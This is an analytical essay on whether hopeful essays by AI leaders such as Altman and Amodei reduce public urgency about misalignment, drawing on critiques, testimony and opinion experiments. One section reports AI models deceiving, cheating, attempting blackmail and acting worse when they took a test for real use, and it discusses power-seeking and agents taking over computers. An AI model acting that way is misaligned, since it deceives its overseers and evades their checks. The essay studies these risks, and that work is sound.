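heise online's *OpenAI boss predicts "age of intelligence"* noted that Altman named no specific reason for publishing *The Intelligence Age* when he did. The technology writer M. G. Siegler tried to work one out. Siegler, in *An AI Call to Arms*, pointed out that OpenAI had just launched a new model, o1, and was raising more than $6 billion. He also wondered whether Altman wanted to coin a phrase that others would repeat, or simply had some time on his hands.

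Siegler's best guess was that Altman was writing for the United Nations General Assembly, whose annual debate was about to open. On this reading, Altman was mainly asking governments to help provide the electricity and other resources that OpenAI couldn't obtain with money alone. Siegler called the request self-serving, though he supported it. He thought Altman discussed jobs at the end because politicians would hesitate to help an industry that might put their voters out of work.

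The essay's content supports Siegler's reading better than its timing does, since Altman stresses the need for infrastructure but never mentions the UN. If Siegler is right, Altman meant to ease worries about work, which was also Pethokoukis's guess about *The Gentle Singularity* the following year. Any easing of fears about misalignment would then be a side effect.

### Barkett's close reading

Emilio Barkett, of Columbia University, is less interested in what the authors intended. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) closely compares *The Intelligence Age* with *Machines of Loving Grace*, using Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim's idea of a "sociotechnical imaginary". This is a shared vision of a desirable future, achieved through science and technology, that institutions uphold and act out in public. Jasanoff and Kim developed the idea by comparing countries, including how the United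 States and South Korea promoted nuclear power. Barkett applies it to companies, which can shape such visions without having to answer to voters.

Barkett argues that the two essays share four rhetorical operations. In the first, which he calls self-exemption, an author disclaims the role of prophet and then acts as one. Amodei objects to people who talk about AI "like a prophet leading their people to salvation", then predicts the end of most disease and a doubled human lifespan. Barkett doesn't accuse him of bad faith. He considers whether the disclaimer is ordinary caution, but answers that caution limits the claims that follow it, while Amodei's forecasts are as large as they would have been without the disclaimer.

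Amodei was objecting to leaders who think they will bring about the future single-handedly, and someone can predict great changes without believing that. There is also little evidence that Altman disclaims prophecy. Barkett cites Altman's concession that AI brings serious challenges, but admitting a risk is different from disclaiming prophecy. Amodei may therefore be the only one of the two who disclaims it.

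The second operation presents AI as inevitable. After listing the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages, Altman writes that "the path to the Intelligence Age is paved with compute, energy, and human will". Barkett observes that a path leads somewhere before anyone decides to walk along it, and that the list makes AI look like the next item in a series, when it results from choices by particular companies and investors. The phrase "human will" could be read as allowing for choice, but Altman is concerned with how much to build and doesn't ask whether to build at all.

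In explaining leverage, Amodei writes that the basic development of AI "seems inevitable" unless the risks stop it, which supports Barkett's reading, although Barkett doesn't quote it. Barkett's more important point is that neither author mentions developing AI more slowly, even to argue against it. Even a worried reader who never considers a slowdown has no reason to demand one from a politician, so the omission could produce resignation as easily as complacency.

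Barkett calls the third operation qualified acknowledgment. An author admits a danger, gives a reason to think people will overcome it, and returns to the same optimistic forecast. Altman's brief concession to risk fits this pattern, because he adds in the same sentence that "the upside is so tremendous". Barkett calls this Altman's only concession, overlooking a later sentence in which Altman says people need to start working now to reduce AI's harms. But Altman's only example there is disruption to jobs, which he plays down.

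The pattern fits Amodei's chapter on governance much less well. Barkett says that Amodei notes the fragility of democracy for several pages and then ends by treating its values as eternal, in the phrase "eternal 1991". But the phrase comes in the middle of the chapter, and Amodei expresses doubts before and after it. He says the entente strategy could "optimistically" lead to an "eternal 1991", and in the next sentence says this would be very difficult to achieve. He then turns to the struggle between democracy and autocracy inside each country, where he says victory is not assured, and finally admits that his ideas for improving democracy may be "unrealistically utopian".

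Barkett proposes a test for whether an acknowledgment affects an essay's argument. It should narrow the author's later claims, introduce real alternatives, or still hold through the rest of the essay. He applies the test to Amodei's opening disclaimers, but the chapter on governance passes it because Amodei's doubts change his forecast. Amodei predicts that AI will improve health but declines to predict that it will strengthen democracy.

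Barkett has a better case about the essay's last pages, where Amodei suggests that fairness and cooperation are a winning strategy, and that humanity was already heading towards democracy and the rule of law, "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency". These pages are noticeably more confident than the earlier chapter. Amodei also mentions misalignment only in passing, so his care over democracy doesn't answer critics who say he neglects that risk.

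The fourth operation makes the companies seem indispensable. Neither author discusses competitors, revenue or investors, but Barkett argues that the companies need only describe "a future that cannot be reached without them". He identifies techniques such as using "we" to mean sometimes humanity and sometimes the company, and dwelling on people who are ill or poor so that critics have to justify any delay. Amodei's point about market forces counts against this reading, because if AI is coming anyway, the world could do without Anthropic. At most, he makes the industry as a whole seem necessary.

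Barkett's paper has some minor errors, none of which changes his argument. He quotes Amodei as writing "quasi-religious" when Amodei wrote "essentially religious", counts two mentions of Anthropic in an essay that contains four, and dates both essays a month late in his introduction.

Barkett chose two hopeful essays by company leaders from the same autumn, so they were bound to have much in common. Another reader could also interpret their caveats differently, as the chapter on governance shows. Barkett himself says that his method can't establish whether readers accept, resist or reinterpret the vision, so his paper is evidence about how the essays present AI, but not about whether they make anyone feel less urgency.

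### Counting patterns in 14 texts

In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), Héctor Pérez-Urbina of the University of Cambridge studied more texts, looking for what he considers an excessive trust in technology's superiority at solving complex social problems, and gave each text a score. He describes himself as a "concerned techno-optimist".

He began with 19 executives and investors with great influence over AI, and found 32 book chapters, opinion pieces and blog posts in which they discussed its effects on society. Each was at least 750 words and dated from 2017 or later. He then kept two texts from each of the seven people who had written most on the subject. Three are venture capitalists, so six of the 14 texts come from people who fund AI companies but don't run them.

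The sample includes only two of the five optimistic essays, *The Intelligence Age* and *Machines of Loving Grace*. The other text by Altman is a July 2024 Washington Post article, and the other by Amodei is a 2023 speech about Anthropic's safety policy. Pérez-Urbina collected the texts in March 2025, before *The Gentle Singularity* or Zuckerberg's letter came out. The letter would also have been too short to include.

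He labelled individual sentences, for example as promising a utopian future or as proposing a remedy that doesn't rely on technology. He counted the labels per 1,000 words and gave the more important ones double weight. This produced a total for the doctrine, *P*, and a total against it, *A*, from which he calculated two scores:

- Adherence = *P* − *A*
- Balance = the smaller of *P* and *A*, divided by *P* + *A*

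A text with 10 points for the doctrine and 5 against it has an adherence of 5 and a balance of one third. A balance of zero means the text is completely one-sided, and a balance of one half means the two sides are equal.

Pérez-Urbina found that ten of the 14 texts both promised a utopian or nearly utopian future and presented technology as the main or inevitable driver of progress. He doesn't list the ten, but he uses *The Intelligence Age* as his example. He also found that in 13 texts the author acknowledged a risk and then answered it in a way that favoured technology. The exception was *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, in which the investor Marc Andreessen acknowledged no risks.

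The second count supports the complacency charge less strongly than it seems to, because it includes Amodei's 2023 speech, which Pérez-Urbina rates as heavily opposed to the doctrine. The count also adds to the doctrine's total whether an author dismisses a danger as scaremongering or proposes a technical solution to it. A leader who called for billions of dollars of research into controlling AI could therefore get a higher adherence score for it. This scoring makes sense for judging whether powerful people neglect laws and institutions, but it is a poor measure of complacency about misalignment, which nobody is likely to solve without technical research.

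Pérez-Urbina and Barkett disagree about Altman's and Amodei's essays. Barkett finds the same structure beneath their different styles. Pérez-Urbina rates Altman's essay as strongly and one-sidedly in favour of techno-optimism, but calls Amodei's "Benign Techno-Optimism" because it combines utopian hopes with arguments that progress isn't automatic and with remedies that don't depend on technology.

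Pérez-Urbina and Barkett disagree largely because they treat caveats differently. Pérez-Urbina gives an author credit for including them, while Barkett asks whether they alter the forecast. Amodei's doubts about democracy do alter his forecast, so Pérez-Urbina's distinction holds up better in that case. But Pérez-Urbina is also suspicious of moderate optimism, which he thinks could be a "strategic shield" protecting the industry from more radical criticism. Neither he nor Barkett has evidence about how audiences respond.

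### The commercial motive and its rivals

Critics who suspect a commercial motive can find support in Rehak's *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2025), which notes that researchers introduced the term "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 proposal for research funding. Rehak suggests that people still talk so much about AGI partly because of companies' business motives and partly because of science fiction.

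The companies needed money. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Amodei estimated that leading developers were working on models costing roughly $1 billion, and he expected them to build $100 billion computing clusters, perhaps by 2027. Investors were unlikely to fund that unless they expected AI to transform the economy. But people who invest billions can ask for private accounts and forecasts, and they learn little from an essay that leaves out revenue. It is more plausible that the essays help raise money indirectly. Barkett draws on research into technological expectations, which finds that promising a technology attracts money, talent and legitimacy, and that these make the promise more likely to come true.

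A hopeful essay could help a company recruit. Amodei told Fridman that Anthropic's research into what happens inside AI models often attracted new staff, and that he encouraged them to tell the companies they had turned down why they chose Anthropic. He hoped competitors would then do more of this research. So he does think about what draws people to his company, but his example was safety research, and a frank essay about danger might recruit such people just as well as a hopeful one about medicine.

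Both authors also wanted to influence governments. Amodei says so openly when he recommends the entente strategy, and Altman does so almost as openly when he appeals for infrastructure. The other texts Pérez-Urbina examines suggest that politics affects what leaders write. In 2020, Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, wrote a balanced and slightly critical article on why AI needed regulation. By February 2025, when governments at a Paris summit were emphasising opportunity more than safety, his writing had become strongly and one-sidedly enthusiastic. But AI had improved enormously in those five years, so he may also have changed his mind. Pérez-Urbina warns that differences between an author's texts may reflect audience and occasion more than a change of belief.

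The authors may have believed what they wrote. McKay's *Conviction and the Path to The Intelligence Age* took Altman's essay as a sign of conviction, although it reported that Mollick had called the essay a victory lap. Amodei includes points a salesman would probably omit, such as the prospect that AI will eventually leave most people with nothing to contribute to the economy. A person can also be both sincere and self-interested, because someone who expects AI to cure cancer has an honest reason to start an AI company and then a financial reason to keep predicting the cure.

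Barkett considers the commercial explanation incomplete rather than wrong. He thinks leaders of firms like OpenAI and Anthropic are drawn to this kind of writing because they have great power over a technology that few outsiders understand, and a hopeful vision makes that power look legitimate. His main evidence is that two rivals with good reasons to sound different produced such similar essays. He accepts that imitation and shared market pressures may explain some of the similarity.

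Some leaders in a similar position have written nothing of the kind, which is a problem for this view. Pérez-Urbina found no eligible texts by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind or Elon Musk of xAI. Barkett limits his claim to firms that combine leading technology with a strong emphasis on safety and an active role in policy debates, and says that only OpenAI and Anthropic qualify. This makes his claim more modest but leaves no third company to test it on.

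### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Timing is the easiest evidence to collect and to misuse. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company has eight important funding or policy events a year, spread evenly, and that an essay counts as suspicious if it appears within a week of one. Those windows cover sixteen weeks, so a randomly timed essay has a 31% chance of looking suspicious. The chance that three such essays all look suspicious is only about 3%, but with 20 events a year it rises to 46%. Siegler suggested several occasions for a single essay, which shows how easily a critic can find one afterwards. A fair test would fix the list of events before looking at the dates of the essays.

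Private records would reveal more about Amodei's motives. If his messages to colleagues contained the same forecasts and doubts as his essay, that would suggest he was sincere, while instructions to soften a passage before a funding round would suggest a commercial motive. Anthropic could also ask job applicants whether the essay had attracted them, but their answers could show only whether it helped recruitment, not whether Amodei wrote it for that purpose.

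Testing the explanation based on position would require comparing what people write before, during and after they run such a company. Altman, for example, warned about superhuman AI in 2015, before he ran OpenAI, and left that danger out of his 2024 essay. Barkett would expect this change, but Altman had also spent years watching AI develop and may have become less afraid of it. People who leave these companies would make a better test, since they keep their knowledge but lose the position. If they went on writing the same kind of essay, the position would explain less than Barkett thinks. Former employees may still own shares, though, so a researcher would also need to know who had sold them.

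Pérez-Urbina recommends comparing leaders' words with their lobbying, product decisions and spending. Decisions that pit belief against profit are the most informative. A leader who takes the risks as seriously as Amodei says he does should sometimes accept a delay that costs the company money, even if no law requires it and no customer would notice.

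## Whether the authors' warnings elsewhere answer the charge

Amodei and Altman had both warned about AI for years before they wrote their hopeful essays, and their defenders think a fair critic should take those warnings into account. That is reasonable when judging whether the two men are honest, but the warnings change an essay's effect only on readers who have also come across them. Someone who reads an essay about curing Alzheimer's probably won't look up the author's Senate testimony.

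### The LessWrong dispute

In late 2024, readers of *Machines of Loving Grace* argued about this on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. One commenter reported that neither "extinction" nor "disempowerment" appeared anywhere on Anthropic's website or Amodei's own, and that "existential" or "existentially" appeared only three times, once in a description of another organisation's work. Anthropic wrote instead about "catastrophic" risk, a term most readers would take to include far smaller disasters, such as $100 million of damage.

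The commenter thought this reflected badly on Amodei whether or not he took extinction seriously. If he didn't, he had let down the employees who joined Anthropic because they thought he did. If he did, he had written a long and readable account of AI's benefits and nothing comparable about its worst danger, an imbalance that would distort the public's picture of AI.

Other commenters pointed out that Amodei opens the essay with the risks and then explains that he is describing what happens if everything goes right. In 2023 he had also discussed existential risk in written testimony to the Senate and signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Another defence was that writing for the public leaves little room for nuance, especially when hostile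 readers will exploit it. Critics replied that this might explain one essay, but not a pattern across everything Anthropic had published.

The two sides hardly disagreed about the facts. Amodei had signed a statement that used the word "extinction", but it appeared on another organisation's website with hundreds of other signatories. His signature is good evidence that he wasn't hiding his views, but it does little to show that readers of the essay knew them.

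### Testimony and stated probabilities

Amodei's Senate testimony of July 2023 was mostly about a nearer danger, that within two or three years AI might help many more people carry out large biological attacks. That October, on the Logan Bartlett Show podcast, he put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for human civilisation at between 10% and 25%. At an Axios conference in September 2025, he gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly".

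Both figures cover more than misalignment. The first explicitly included people misusing AI and countries fighting over it, and the second was at least as broad. They also leave a 75% to 90% chance that things go well, as Amodei himself pointed out. But he left the first figure out of *Machines of Loving Grace*, published a year later, though including it would have taken only one sentence. Readers learned that he was assuming everything would go right, but not that he had put the chance of a catastrophe as high as one in four.

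Altman's public statements changed more. Soon after his 2015 blog post on the threat to humanity's existence, he wrote a second one arguing that governments should regulate superhuman AI. At a hearing in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted the first post to Altman but suggested that Altman may have had jobs in mind, and Altman's reply was about jobs. When another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, objected that Altman still hadn't named his worst fear, Altman said it was that the industry would cause significant harm to the world. He asked Congress for an agency to license the most capable models, and two weeks later he signed the same statement on extinction as Amodei.

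In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that it would be "disastrous" for America's lead if companies needed government approval before releasing powerful AI. That requirement is very close to the licensing he had asked for two years earlier. Chinese companies had become much stronger competitors since then, which may explain the change. But his strongest warnings were at least two years old when he published *The Gentle Singularity* a month after the hearing, and the essay fits what he was telling legislators at the time.

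OpenAI had been franker than Anthropic in one respect, although its chief executive was more reassuring than Anthropic's. In 2023 OpenAI mentioned both human extinction and disempowerment in the second paragraph of its web page about "superalignment", its project to control superintelligence. The LessWrong commenter contrasted this with Anthropic's silence.

### "The Adolescence of Technology"

The commenter had sarcastically dismissed the idea that Amodei would soon write about the dangers as thoroughly and accessibly as he had about the benefits. Amodei eventually did so in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), which Kahn says is 20,000 words long, about 50% longer than *Machines of Loving Grace*.

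Amodei presents the two essays as a pair. The first described a civilisation that had safely grown up, and the second describes the dangerous years before that. He repeats his definition of powerful AI and asks readers to imagine that a country of 50 million such geniuses appears in about 2027. A national security adviser would have five worries:

- The country might have hostile aims of its own.
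- Terrorists might use its inhabitants to cause destruction.
- A dictator or a company might control it and seize power.
- It might cause mass unemployment or concentrate wealth, even if it traded peacefully.
- The speed of change might do harm that nobody had foreseen.

Amodei calls the first worry "autonomy risks". He now gives it a whole chapter, after covering it in a single bracketed remark in 2024.

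He rejects two opposite views of it. One is that AI systems will simply do what their developers train them to do. He answers that models have already deceived people, cheated and attempted blackmail in tests. The other is that powerful AI will inevitably seek power. Its proponents argue that developers train AI on many different tasks and that gaining power helps with nearly all of them, so a system could learn to seek power in general and keep doing so in the real world, at people's expense.

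Amodei thinks this argument is vague and has been mistaken for a proof. In his view, it assumes that an AI system pursues one narrow goal, whereas real models pick up a wide range of humanlike personalities from their training text. He argues more modestly that training produces many strange behaviours, that some of these will persist, and that some of the persistent ones will be destructive. A model might treat the world as a video game that it wins by eliminating every other player, or take an idea about animal rights so far that it decides to exterminate humanity. He thinks misalignment is a real risk, but not one that theory shows to be inevitable or probable.

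His evidence includes an experiment in which Anthropic told its model, Claude, not to cheat, but trained it in environments where cheating was possible. Claude cheated, and then began to behave destructively. According to Amodei, this was because it had come to see itself as a bad person. Researchers solved the problem by telling it to cheat whenever it could, because this would help them find flaws in the environments. Cheating no longer meant disobeying, and the destructive behaviour stopped.

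Safety tests may not catch such problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised that it was being tested in some of Anthropic's evaluations. In another experiment, researchers altered a model's internals so that it would treat a test as real use, and it behaved worse. A model can therefore pass its tests and still be dangerous, a risk that Altman's example of social media feeds does not illustrate.

Amodei proposes four defences: training models to have a stable and good character, examining their inner workings, monitoring them and publishing what goes wrong, and passing laws. He would start with laws requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, and would support stricter ones if stronger evidence appeared. He thinks humanity's odds are good if people act decisively and carefully.

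He also tells readers to avoid "doomerism", meaning both the belief that disaster is inevitable and a "quasi-religious" way of thinking about AI risk. He says that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible people became the most prominent and demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. This led to a backlash, and by 2025 and 2026 politicians were paying more attention to AI's opportunities than to its risks.

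Amodei blames policymakers' complacency on people who overstated the danger. He doesn't consider whether hopeful essays by AI company leaders, including his own, also contributed. Both explanations could be true, and he offers no evidence to distinguish them.

### Objections to the warning

In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz said that Amodei's essay was good in many ways and slightly improved his opinion of Anthropic. But he also accused Amodei of telling people to take the danger seriously while warning them not to take it too seriously or speak about it too plainly. He objected to the term "autonomy risks", which he thought sounded "very nice and civilized" for a danger that could kill everyone. This is a little unfair, since Amodei writes repeatedly about AI exterminating humanity in the chapter on these risks, though someone who only skimmed the headings could miss it.

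A more serious objection is that Amodei misdescribes the people who are more worried than he is. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best known of them, who says that he used single-goal AIs as examples only because they are easier to explain, and that an AI with a hundred goals would have just as much use for power. Yudkowsky is right about this, so Amodei's remark about a single narrow goal doesn't refute him. Amodei's point about humanlike personalities is harder to answer, because a system with humanlike motives might hold back from taking power even when power would be useful. Mowshowitz expects such complexity to disappear as systems become more capable, but experiments on present models can't settle whether it will.

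Mowshowitz also agrees with a criticism by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that Amodei considers only a modest increase in capability. A country of geniuses would quickly build something more capable than itself, and the methods that controlled the geniuses might fail on their successors. Amodei himself writes that AI may be only one or two years from building the next generation on its own, but his five worries all concern the geniuses and not what they would build. He had made the same simplification in his hopeful essay, and it makes the future look safer in both essays.

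Harlan Stewart, another critic whom Mowshowitz quotes, accuses Amodei of reversing the burden of proof. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that it should assume alignment might be extremely hard unless it had sufficient evidence otherwise. In 2026 Amodei wrote that much stronger action would depend on stronger evidence of danger. These statements contradict each other less than they seem to, because the first was about how Anthropic should behave and the second comes from a passage mainly about what governments should force on everyone. Amodei also says elsewhere in the essay that a credible risk is enough for Anthropic to make significant sacrifices. But Anthropic's reason in 2023 was that signs of danger might be sudden and hard to spot, which is also a problem for governments that wait for clear evidence.

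The essay's conclusion disappointed these critics most. Amodei wrote that stopping AI or even slowing it substantially was "fundamentally untenable", because others would carry on. He thought a slight slowdown might be possible if democracies first denied chips to their rivals. Readers who accepted everything he said about the danger therefore had fairly little to demand, and might well become resigned rather than complacent.

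Quartz described the essay as both a threat assessment and a positioning statement for Amodei's company, and focused less on whether he had gone far enough.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier" and its sequel

Amodei went further in two later essays. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he compared governments to Treebeard, the slow-moving tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings*. According to The Decoder, he also rejected the claim that the AI industry merely had a public relations problem, and called the public's concern justified. An author who wanted to keep the public calm would be very unlikely to call its concern justified.

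In September, eight months after calling a substantial slowdown untenable, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they make AI more capable. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over a large share of the computers on the internet and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

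He proposed a plan with three steps and did not ask anyone to halt training. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, and Anthropic committed to this at once. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress. Finally, democracies would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments.

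Amodei argued that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous models from the weak ones available then. He compared such research to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. By 2026, he thought an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. This is a coherent reason for changing his advice, but it also means that his call to slow down can't show what he was holding back in 2024, since the call relies on later events.

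Altman agreed the same day that the industry needed to "pace the frontier", and promised to admit independent evaluators too. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that the following day he said companies needn't wait for new laws or a competition law exemption to begin. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis also supported a slower pace. Altman's position was a marked change from *The Gentle Singularity*, although he announced it in short posts rather than an essay of similar length.

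Some readers distrusted the appeal. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, describes interpretations ranging from marketing before Anthropic's public share sale to a plan that was far too weak. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning it. A slowdown could therefore suit Anthropic. Karpf's main objection, though, was that the industry should not be allowed to regulate itself, and this would stand even if Amodei were entirely sincere.

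In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei objects to the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the risk depends on how carefully people build and govern AI, and that the right choices can make it very small. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the essay also disclosed a delay in Anthropic's own training.

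This fairly corrects anyone who quotes a probability, including Amodei's own 25%, as if nothing could change it. But like "if everything goes right" in the hopeful essay, it leaves readers to ask how likely people are to make the right choices. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei always feels obliged to begin with AI's great potential, and that he asserts, without argument, that the risks can be made small.

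Lifland (2026) also thought Amodei was too confident. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, he called the essay a step in the right direction but estimated that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable.

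Amodei wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Lifland supports the idea, but he projects from his model that it would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. He stresses that these figures are very uncertain. If they are roughly right, a reader of Amodei's most urgent essay could still overestimate how much time its remedies would add.

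### Half of a balanced case, or a correction

*Machines of Loving Grace* can be read as having always been half of a balanced case. Amodei wrote at its start that most people underestimated the risks, and he had already given his 10% to 25% estimate publicly. Four months later, in its statement on the Paris AI summit, Anthropic warned that "time is short" and asked that the next meeting make the risks a central subject. Much of the experimental evidence in *The Adolescence of Technology* dates from 2025, so he couldn't have included it in the first essay.

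The later essays can also be read as conceding that the first one misled people. Amodei says in *The Adolescence of Technology* that he has always tried to tell the truth about the situation but is now doing so "more explicitly and with greater urgency". A critic can fairly ask why he was less explicit before. New experiments explain only part of the change, because the argument about power-seeking is, by his own account, at least 20 years old. In October 2024 he could have described that argument and explained why he doubted it.

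The first reading describes Amodei's intentions better. He repeated his warnings too often, and at too much risk to his company's relations with the government, to have been aiming for complacency. But his essay on the risks came 15 months after the hopeful one of October 2024, and anyone who formed an opinion or advised a minister in between did so without it.

Altman has much less claim to this defence. He never published a companion to his hopeful essays, and while writing them he was arguing against a form of regulation he had once requested. His warnings came mainly before and after that period. His full record therefore makes *The Gentle Singularity* look worse, because it shows that he knew how to describe the danger plainly and had stopped doing so.

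How much the warnings corrected any false impression depends on how many people read both kinds of essay, and neither Amodei nor Altman has published those figures. Few people are likely to have read both of Amodei's essays in full, if only because of their length. At 240 words a minute, the hopeful essay takes nearly an hour to read and the warning almost an hour and a half.

Many people probably saw the warning only in a shorter form. Mowshowitz links to a social media summary with three million views, though some of those viewers may have just scrolled past it. By his account, the summary mainly presented Amodei as the reasonable man between two extremes. People who read only the summary would have learned that a sensible expert was worried about AI, but also that others were too worried, so it could have left them more alarmed or less.

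## Experiments on whether hopeful messages reduce urgency

Researchers can test whether an essay alarms or calms its readers by randomly choosing who reads it. The groups then differ, on average, only in what they read, so any later difference in worry must come from the text or from chance. No known experiment has tested any of the five optimistic essays this way. The evidence on whether they reduce readers' sense of urgency is therefore indirect, and most of it comes from much shorter messages.

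One survey used a passage that appears in Sam Altman's *The Gentle Singularity*. For *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) surveyed almost 6,200 Americans and showed voters statements by five public figures without naming them. Altman's statement was that AI will speed up science and that the future can be vastly better than the present; 38% of voters agreed and 18% disagreed. For a statement by the investor Marc Andreessen calling AI development a moral obligation, 32% agreed and 31% disagreed. The survey didn't test whether Altman's words made anyone more or less worried, and someone can agree with him about science and still fear misalignment.

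*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tested a similar kind of writing on AI experts. Each participant read one of four texts for up to five minutes. One was an excerpt from *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay about very rapid AI progress. Two were warnings by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bill Joy, and the last was a WIRED article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Before and after reading, participants rated nine statements, including one that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI. They became slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

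Field suggests that experts hold firm worldviews that a short text won't shift. But only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per text, and with groups that small an experiment can reliably detect only very large effects. None of the texts was hopeful either, so the experiment shows at most that one short reading may have little effect on experts.

### Short messages about AI's benefits and harms

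*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants. The researchers recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants saw five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, except for a control group that saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in style wouldn't affect the answers.

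The existential-risk headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, ratings rose by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, or 6% to 7% of the scale's range. On a ten-point scale they rose by 0.31, but that result was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses. The researchers found no consistent evidence that the headlines distracted people from immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Participants thought these harms more likely than catastrophe regardless of what they had read.

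The complacency charge depends more on the people who read about benefits. Hoes and Gilardi plot this group's ratings but report effect sizes only for the existential-risk headlines, so their article doesn't settle whether good news about AI makes people less concerned. Their published data may already contain the answer. The first two experiments also measured support for AI policies and whether people would sign a petition for responsible AI development. Another researcher could use those responses to check whether good news made people less willing to act.

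Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) report the effects of good news in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*. They randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read a short text about AI's environmental benefits, one about its environmental costs, or nothing. Participants then answered questions on scales from −100 to 100. The table shows how many points each text moved the average answer.

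| Outcome | Positive text | Negative text |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI will help the environment | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Belief that AI will be good for humanity | +1.8 (not significant) | −10.5 |
| Support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies | −4.2 (not significant) | +5.4 |
| Support for subsidies for AI-controlled heating and cooling | +15.4 | −6.3 |

Brodeur and his colleagues write in their abstract that positive messages lowered support for regulation. This fits the complacency charge, but the evidence is weak. The 4.2-point fall wasn't significant even by a one-sided test, which looks only for a fall. The published figures imply that the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 1. When the researchers attributed the positive text to a news outlet, support fell by 6.0 points, which was significant by the same lenient test.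 The control group's average was about 42, so readers of good news still supported regulation fairly strongly.

The positive text also changed people's views of AI's environmental effects about five times as much as it changed their support for regulation. A reader of *Machines of Loving Grace* could likewise become much more hopeful about curing cancer and still want almost as much regulation as before.

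The negative text made people more pessimistic about AI's overall effect on humanity, while the positive text made them hardly any more hopeful. If this holds for other subjects, praise for AI in medicine may do little to calm fears about AI in general. But Brodeur and colleagues point out that their positive text was mainly about saving energy in buildings, while the negative one covered AI more broadly. The optimistic essays promise benefits in nearly every part of life, so they may affect general attitudes more than a text about energy use in buildings does.

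An older American survey experiment also found that written messages could change support for AI. Some participants read that AI would bring social progress, others that it would open Pandora's box, and others read both or neither. Pictures of friendly or menacing machines had no effect by themselves but could have an effect when shown with the text.

### Hopeful and fearful articles about the same danger

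The closest comparison of hope with fear comes from an unpublished master's dissertation. Its author randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles or none. All three explained that AI might cause a catastrophe through misuse or misalignment. The fearful article covered only the dangers, the hopeful one stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

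Participants rated the existential risk from AI from 1 to 7. The fearful article raised their ratings most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. Among people who read no article, 2% gave the highest rating, compared with 9% of those who read the fearful article. A hopeful article that describes the danger can therefore leave people more worried than reading nothing would, but less worried than a franker article would. Defenders of the essays tend to make the first comparison and critics make the second, so both sides of the complacency dispute could cite this result.

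The results for policy were different. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI, with no significant differences between them. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, apparently because they thought regulation would work and found the article more credible. The fearful article won the most support for a six-month pause in some AI development, and readers who felt more hopeful tended to support a pause less.

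These results come from only one article of each kind, all written by the same person. The hopeful article may have differed from the fearful one in clarity or detail as well as mood. The author also tested many outcomes, which makes chance findings more likely, and called the work highly imperfect. More importantly, even the hopeful article was about the danger. Amodei's and Altman's essays are mostly about benefits, and a reader could finish *The Intelligence Age* without learning about misalignment.

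Franker warnings might also fail to mobilise people. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. They argue that people defend themselves against reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to a danger nobody has experienced. They want the public to campaign for AI regulation, which gives them a stake in which messages work but no obvious reason to favour one theme.

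These findings complicate the critics' case. If Altman had written more about losing control of AI, his readers might have believed him and done nothing about it. The findings are consistent with the experiments in which warnings raised people's estimates of the risk, since someone may come to think extinction more likely and still prefer to campaign about their children's jobs.

### Hope that someone is solving the problem, and hope that action can solve it

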